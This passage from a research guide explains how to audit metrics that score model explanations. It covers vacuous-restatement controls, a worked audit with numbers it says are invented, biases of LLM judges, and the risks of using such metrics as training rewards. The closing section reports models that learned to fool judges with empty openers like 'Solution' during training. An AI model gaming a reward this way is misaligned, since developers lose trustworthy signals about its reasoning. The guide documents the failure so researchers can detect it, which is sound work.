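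Any evidence of a writer's native language must have been in the essay, but Qwen's activations seem to have encoded more of it than its answers to direct questions showed. An auditor could therefore learn something about Qwen from the descriptions that prompting it with the essay usually didn't reveal. A better reader might find most of the same information in the essay, so the result depends on which reader serves as the baseline.

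## How to run the check and read the result

A researcher who wants to check a metric must first decide what a high score should mean, because a restatement deserves a low score as a reason but a high one as a report of the model's answer. The check has five steps:

1. State in one sentence what a high score should mean.
2. Choose control explanations that lack exactly that and keep as much else as possible.
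3. Match the controls to the real explanations in length and style.
4. Score every text on the same questions.
5. Report the ranking, then the average difference per question for the important pairs, with a margin of error.

The choice of control depends largely on the sentence from step 1. If a high score should mean that the explanation gives a reason, the control is the vacuous baseline. If it should mean that a tool reveals something about a model, the control is whatever the user can see without the tool. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) used the second kind of control to test three tools that read a model's activations. An AI agent predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of the tools. None of the tools improved on the transcript alone. They changed some predictions,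 but misled the agent about as much as they helped.

For ECQA, the control should match the real explanations in length, so the longer restatements of Sun and colleagues work better than a single sentence. If the real explanations use "because", the control should also use it, followed by a clause that only repeats the question. A language model can write such controls quickly, but it may include a real reason, so someone should read a sample.

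If the metric trains its own evaluator, the researcher must also decide which explanations to train it on. An evaluator trained only on human explanations may handle a bare label badly because the format is unfamiliar. Training a separate evaluator for each type of text avoids this, but each one may then learn that type's shortcuts. Either choice is defensible if the researcher reports it.

For the last step, let dᵢ be the score of the gold explanation for question i minus the score of the control for the same question. With n questions, an approximate 95% interval for the average difference is

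mean(d) ± 1.96 × SD(d) / √n

Subtracting within each question removes the variation that comes from some questions being easier than others. The interval doesn't cover variation between training runs, which can be larger. For example, in *FRAME*, the bare label's score on e-SNLI averaged −1.7 points over three runs of the RQ-style metric, with a standard deviation of 8.25. This is little evidence that the true score is below zero.

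### A worked audit

Suppose a team has a metric that scores explanations from 0 to 100, where a high score should mean the explanation gives a good reason. The team scores seven texts for each of 200 multiple-choice questions. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gold with the label appended | 71 |
| Gold | 62 |
| Long vacuous baseline, which denies the wrong options | 58 |
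| Short vacuous baseline | 49 |
| Label alone | 47 |
| Input alone | 6 |
| Empty explanation | 0 |

| Comparison | Average difference | SD of the differences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold minus short baseline | 13 | 30 | 8.8 to 17.2 |
| Gold minus long baseline | 4 | 30 | −0.2 to 8.2 |
| Gold with label minus gold | 9 | 20 | 6.2 to 11.8 |

If the team had used only the short baseline, it would have reported a clear pass. The gold explanation's lead over the long baseline is small. The true lead could be zero, but it could also be 8 points, so the result doesn't show that the two texts score equally. If the true difference is 4 points, the team would need about 440 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

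The bare label scores three quarters as high as the gold explanation, which suggests leakage, so the team splits the questions by whether the gold explanation states the answer.

| | Gold | Gold with the label appended | Long vacuous baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold states the answer (140 questions) | 71 | 71 | 58 |
| Gold doesn't state it (60 questions) | 41 | 71 | 58 |

The gold explanation's small overall lead over the restatement averages two large differences in opposite directions. When the gold explanation leaves the reader to work out the answer, it scores 17 points lower than the restatement. If the differences within that group have a standard deviation of 27, the interval runs from about 10 to 24 points. Adding the label to these explanations raises their scores to the level of the others.

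The team still can't tell why gold explanations that state the answer beat the restatement by 13 points. The reasons may raise the score, or those explanations may repeat the answer more often. To help decide between these, the team could add a reason from a different question to each restatement. If that text also scores about 71, the metric isn't responding to whether the reason fits the question.

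### Common patterns

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous baseline and label alone both score high | The metric measures how easily a reader can recover the answer | Separate gold explanations that state the answer from those that don't |
| Among the controls, only the input alone scores high | The evaluator doesn't otherwise see the question, or the metric counts shared words | Give the evaluator the question in both predictions |
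| Gold rises when the label is appended | The metric rewards leakage, or the evaluator can't get from the reasons to the answer | Repeat with a stronger evaluator |
| Everything scores near zero | The evaluator already knows the answer, or it ignores explanations | Check its accuracy without any explanation, then with the label |
| Vacuous baseline scores high, label alone low | The metric rewards length, fluency or overlap with the question, or it resists only blunt statements of the label | Pad the bare label with neutral text |
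| Long baseline scores well above the short one | The metric rewards length or the denial of wrong options | Add filler that denies nothing |
| Irrelevant text scores as high as gold | The metric rewards any new content | Swap explanations between questions |
| Empty explanation doesn't score zero | The two evaluators differ in training, or a judge has a default rating | Report the other scores relative to this one |

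These causes can occur together, so a pattern suggests what to test next but doesn't prove a cause. Scores near zero are easy to mistake for a pass because the restatement does score low. REV gave scores near zero on StrategyQA. Its high score for a repeated question is an example of the input-only pattern.

### Other ways to test a metric

*FRAME* has two more axioms besides the requirement that the model's own label get the highest score. The label's score should change little when the label is reworded but a lot when its meaning changes, and it should stay steady whether the model is good or bad at its task. Chan and colleagues tested the last axiom by varying the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of wrong labels in that data, and by separating the model's correct answers from its mistakes.

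No existing metric met all three criteria. Rewording did not affect the LAS-style metric, but changes in meaning moved it by only about 5 points on e-SNLI and 15 and 22 on two versions of CoS-E. They moved the RQ-style metric by about 41, 83 and 84 points, respectively. With both metrics, the label's score differed by 20 to 33 points between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. An evaluator without pretraining reduced that gap to between 2 and 6 points, but on CoS-E it was much less sensitive to changes in meaning than the RQ-style metric.

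A metric that only detected the label would satisfy all three requirements, so *FRAME* can't replace the vacuous baseline as a test of whether scores depend on reasons. But the second and third are also useful for gold explanations. A metric whose scores change when someone rewords a reason has a problem that a ranking of controls could miss.

Another approach is to make a model write bad explanations by withholding information from it. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, the explanation generator normally receives a picture as the premise, a written hypothesis and the label. Sia and colleagues withheld all but one of these and scored the results with three faithfulness metrics:

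- LAS.
- LRA, their name for the test by Wiegreffe and colleagues of whether answers and explanations break down at the same noise level.
- FTC, their own metric, which uses the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis and then checks the model's new answer. If the explanation is that a dog is an animal, "The dog is barking at the girl" becomes "The animal is barking at the girl", and the model should give the answer that logic predicts.

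| What the generator received | LAS | LRA | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, hypothesis and label | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.126 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.035 | 0.561 | −0.200 |
| Picture only | −0.063 | 0.298 | −0.055 |
| Label only | 0.068 | 0.630 | −0.245 |

Explanations written from the label alone scored highest on LAS, while the fully informed explanations scored highest on LRA and FTC. The LAS difference is only 0.021 and has no margin of error. METEOR scores, which measure overlap with a human explanation, were nearly the same for the hypothesis-only explanations (0.233) and the fully informed ones (0.245).

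The same generator writes all these texts, so they should resemble real explanations more closely than a hand-built sentence does. However, the researcher knows only what the generator lacked, not what its text contains. A text written without the picture may describe it correctly by chance, and Sia and colleagues acknowledge that even a fully informed generator may write unfaithful explanations.

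### Language models as judges

Many developers now ask a language model to rate each explanation instead of training an evaluator. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, who all said automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to measure explanation quality or similar properties. The five who worked at large technology companies said such judges were almost always the default for open-ended text. One participant considered "making sense of the score" the most important problem.

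There is little published evidence on how current judges rate plain restatements. Most research on length and tone concerns chatbot answers, not explanations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judges favour longer responses, and that fake references and rich formatting sway them. One of the studies it cites found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) adds that polite or emotional wording may raise a score. A long, well-formatted restatement could benefit from all of these biases, but this needs testing for each judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) sampled 1,000 examples from a benchmark for reward models and concluded that judges that reason before rating seem better at disregarding length and order.

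The most relevant figures come from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which tested judges on explanations of why a request was denied when there were several reasons. An explanation was valid as advice if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were correct, whether acting on them would work, and general quality. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random valid explanation above a random invalid one. Guessing would give 0.5.

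| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, correct reasons | AUROC, would work | AUROC, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges may have judged correctness accurately despite the low figures for it. An explanation can give one true reason for a denial and omit another, so its reasons are correct but following its advice would fail. The same judge can look almost useless or almost perfect at identifying good advice, depending on the question in the prompt.

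The other questions in the prompt can also affect a judge's quality ratings. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate call, its AUROC for 700 of these explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so part of its earlier accuracy came from having just assessed whether the advice would work. An audit should therefore use the same prompt as the later study, with the questions in the same order. A judge that has just answered "Does this add anything to the answer?" will probably rate restatements lower than one that only rates quality.

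An explanation can also affect how a judge rates the answer itself. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate attempts at persuasion. The study's controls suggest that the shift comes partly from support for the particular answer, not just from the presence of extra text.

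Control explanations have already proved practical for testing LLM judges. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to check whether explanations of product recommendations mentioned sustainability as intended. As a negative control, the judge also checked explanations based only on the customer's preferences, and it found no sustainability content in any of them. This rules out a judge that reports sustainability content in every explanation, although detecting a topic is easier than detecting a reason.

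Another common check is agreement with an expert, but it needs enough examples to be reliable. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), several judges reached "fair" agreement with a legal expert (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the study had only 30 documents, and its confidence intervals showed that these scores were unreliable.

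### Scoring rules in recent papers

Some scoring rules explicitly reward features that restatements have. In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) train models to rank explanations for language inference. They assign each training explanation to one of five quality classes and draw its score at random from that class's range.

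| Class | Range |
|---|---|
| Gold | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Good | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Fair | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Poor | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Nonsense | 0.00 to 0.30 |

A formula then adds 0.05 if the text names the label, 0.03 if it contains a word such as "because" or "therefore", and 0.02 if it shares enough words with the input.

These bonuses total at most 0.10. Even with all of them, the template for a fair explanation, a bare restatement ("The premise supports the hypothesis"), couldn't score above 0.80, and on average it would stay well below gold. A penalty for brevity could do as much harm as all the bonuses together, because it takes 0.10 from gold and good explanations of fewer than 15 words. For example, "Playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance" would lose points, although it gives a real reason in ten words.

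The templates for the higher classes are a bigger concern. The good template for entailment says that the premise entails the hypothesis "because they convey compatible information", which would fit any pair with that label. The gold template is a longer vacuous baseline that quotes both sentences in full, joins them with "directly supports" and adds that the premise provides enough information to conclude that the hypothesis is true. The problem should be smaller on e-SNLI, where human explanations fill the gold class instead. Still, a ranking model trained on these templates could learn to prefer long restatements to short ones. Bailleux and colleagues report perfect rankings from their largest models, but a model could achieve that just by recognising templates.

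*XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting manipulated images, takes the opposite approach and penalises empty explanations. It uses a language model to list the parts of the image that an explanation cites as evidence, then compares the list with one from a reference explanation. An explanation that cites nothing gets a precision of zero if the reference cites something. A general conclusion such as "this image is fake" doesn't count as evidence.

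This rule should catch the bare label but not a text that names the right object without saying what is wrong with it. Narang and colleagues therefore use a second score for whether the explanation contains the same visual observations as the reference. When five people independently explained the same ten images, their agreement was only 0.50 on objects and 0.44 on observations, so a good explanation may score far below 1. An audit should include a second human explanation to show how high a score is realistic.

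A judge's instructions can also let a vacuous explanation score well. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that decide whether social media claims are true and explain why. A judge rates each explanation's informativeness from 1 to 5, based on whether it provides new knowledge beyond the claim. Unlike the instructions to the human raters of ECQA and StrategyQA explanations, this criterion doesn't exclude the answer, so a judge could count the verdict itself as new knowledge. Seven models averaged between 3.5 and 4.2. Those averages would be easier to interpret next to the score of a text that repeats the claim and calls it false.

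### When a metric becomes a training reward

A flaw in a metric does more damage when developers train a model to maximise the score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes explanations, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write those that score well. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best possible policy under that penalty gives each explanation r the probability

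p(r) ∝ p₀(r) × exp( score(r) / β )

where p₀(r) is its original probability. Suppose that 5% of a model's explanations are restatements, that restatements score 0.9 and the rest 0.6, and that β is 0.1. Each restatement's weight then grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, relative to the others, and restatements rise from 5% to about 51% of the output. If the scores were the other way round, they would fall to about 0.3%. With equal scores the share would stay at 5%, but any added reward for brevity would favour restatements, because giving a reason takes more words.

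Models can learn to write empty texts that score well. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges that compare a solution with a reference answer sometimes accepted a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase, such as "Solution", with no reasoning after it. A review, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes a model that learned this by itself during training and ended up writing little except such openings. These texts are even emptier than a restatement, since they don't contain the answer. Training the judge on augmented data made it considerably more resistant to them.

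Using a metric to select training data has a milder version of the same effect, because the model learns to imitate whatever scored well. Wang and colleagues generated 948,000 explanations and kept 200,000, partly according to how much each step raised a model's confidence in the verdict:

Δ = log P(verdict | claim, all steps) − log P(verdict | claim, all steps except this one)

A step that merely announces the verdict could score highly, unless another step also gives it away.

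The paper includes a label-only control, which trains models on the sentence "This message is [Label]." On a set of political claims, the 4-billion-parameter model was 40% accurate after this training and 87% after training on the selected explanations. The model learned more from the explanations than from the labels alone, but the explanations also gave it much more text to write before its verdict. Training on long restatements would show how much of the improvement came from the explanations' content.

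A metric that passes the check before training can still fail later, because the researcher tests only a handful of controls while the model tries many thousands of texts. Developers should therefore repeat the check during training and read the highest-scoring explanations. They can also delete the reasons from those explanations and score them again. If the scores hardly change, the model is being rewarded for something other than the reasons.
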